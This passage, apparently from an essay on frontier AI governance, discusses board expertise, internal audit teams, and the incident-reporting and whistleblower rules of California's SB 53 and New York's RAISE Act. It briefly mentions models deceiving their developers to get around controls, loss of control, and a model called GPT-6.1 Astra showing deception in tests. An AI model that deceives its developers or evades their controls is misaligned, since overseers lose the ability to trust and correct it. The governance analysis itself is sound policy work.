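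Expertise on the board has mixed effects on safety staff's incentives too. Suppose a thorough test is worth 2 to a researcher if nobody else would find the fault. If the directors investigated for themselves and would find it 30% of the time, the test would be worth only 1.4 to her, because her work would sometimes be redundant. But directors who understand the subject can also tell a thorough test from a superficial one. If they recognised her work half the time, and recognition brought her a budget or promotion worth 2, the total would rise to 2.4. If recognition were worth only 1, the total would be 1.9, slightly less than the 2 she would get under a board without expertise.

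An expert board may also reject recommendations that a less confident one would have approved without much thought. As in Stephenson's examples, these rejections would discourage research mainly if the board and the researchers still disagreed once they knew the facts. Directors who accepted more risk could then use the researchers' findings to justify a release the researchers oppose.

In Christiano's case, the gain from recognition seems likely to exceed the loss from redundancy. He is one member of a committee that reviews major releases, and he is unlikely to repeat months of tests himself. He has also done this kind of research, so at least one director could recognize the effort safety staff put into a difficult evaluation. He can't reward that effort on his own, because executives appoint the Safety Advisory Group and provide the resources to carry out the framework.

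### Internal auditors who answer to the board

A board can also employ an internal audit team, which checks how well the organisation manages its risks and reports directly to the board. Such teams are standard in banks and listed companies, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little sign that anyone checks frontier companies' overall governance in this way. The European Union's Code of Practice gives the companies that sign it a reason to start doing so, because they must make someone responsible for assuring the board that they are managing their most serious risks properly.

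An internal audit team would supplement the safety team. It would check whether the safety team's tests measure what they are supposed to, whether systems such as access controls and monitoring work in practice, and whether the right people approve releases. Gomez and colleagues warn against checking only the approvals, which are the easiest to audit. The credit bureau Equifax had documented procedures for handling risks before its 2017 data breach but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

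Few people can do this work, and many of them are already on the safety team. If they move to the audit team, they may end up judging controls they recently designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, which would protect independence but also keep people away from the systems they know best. Hiring an outside firm avoids that conflict, but outsiders understand the company less well, and the company may not want to show them its most sensitive material.

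Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which a permanent chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The chief auditor would have time to build relationship-specific knowledge, and the specialists would bring skills developed elsewhere. A company can also change its mix of in-house and outside auditors as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

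Major AI models appear about every 110 days, but internal auditors usually return to a high-risk area only once a year. Their findings on a model's refusals will be out of date within months, though findings on who approves releases may stay accurate for some time. With more frequent audits, staff would have to spend more time giving interviews and producing documents when they could be testing models. Gomez and colleagues suggest a rapid review of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

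Having internal auditors report to the board is meant to let them speak freely about management. In a 2010 article, Carolyn Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose tested whether it does. They asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the fraud risk in a case, and varied both the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

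Auditors who reported to the audit committee gave lower ratings of fraud risk than those who reported to management. They also saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to the committee, and Norman, Rose and Rose attribute the lower ratings to this fear. The fear may arise because managers can quietly fix a problem they hear about first, whereas a warning to the directors may embarrass people the auditor works with every day.

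The auditors in the experiment were given their evidence, so the result does not show whether the reporting line affects how hard people look for it. A fictional case can't reproduce a long relationship with a particular board. Still, the result is a warning for AI companies. A safety researcher who reported to directors but depended on executives for her pay and next project could be in the same position as those auditors. Like Prat's bridge inspector, an auditor who expects to soften a finding has less reason to establish it. Companies might avoid this by giving the board control over the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, but Norman, Rose and Rose's result doesn't show that this would be enough.

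### Reports to California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Like the Illinois law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

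Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

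New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires the outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents may never have to report one. Suppose better monitoring would reveal an incident that the company would otherwise miss. Reporting it would cost $5 million in lost business and legal work, and repairing the fault early would save $3 million, leaving a net cost of $2 million. If there is a one-in-five chance that the incident would come to light anyway, monitoring pays only if being caught unaware would cost more than $10 million. A $1 million fine is much too small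 to make monitoring worthwhile, and it might not apply to a company that didn't know about the incident. Most of the incentive to monitor would have to come from lawsuits, customers and the executives' own concern about the danger.

California's law reduces this problem in two ways. Deception that a company discovers in a test designed to provoke it does not count as an incident, so a safety team can test for deception without having to report it within 15 days. If GPT-6.1 Astra's deception appeared only in such tests, OpenAI would not have had to report it as an incident. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. If that cut the cost of reporting in the example from $5 million to $2 million, the value of early repair would exceed the cost of reporting, and the company would gain from monitoring even if nobody else would ever have discovered the incident.

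American aviation regulators go further by usually waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar rule would make discovering a problem even less risky for AI companies, although it would have to exclude those that had ignored a danger they knew about.

The duty to assess risks is more direct, since a company can't summarise an assessment it has not done. But the company writes its own framework, as in Illinois, so it decides how much assessment to promise. OpenAI's official framework under the California law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices beyond the legal requirements. Any company has a reason to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that a state can enforce.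 State officials who can't judge a test may also reward long summaries more than good research, as courts can when they see only part of an agency's work.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act, the employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. An engineer on a product team who found the same danger would generally have to rely on California's broader whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, so staff there also depend on their state's general law.

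This protection makes information more valuable to the people it covers. If executives reject a researcher's warning, she can take it to someone else, which has the same effect as the board review in the earlier table. The company can't lawfully dismiss her for doing so. An employer might respond by letting fewer people see sensitive results, and the researchers it shut out would learn less.

The Act also requires large developers to let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share the reports and the company's response with its officers and directors every quarter. The board can therefore learn about a problem from the people who found it, even if executives would rather not inform it. This removes some of the benefit executives get from keeping quiet, but only if the company has let someone investigate in the first place.
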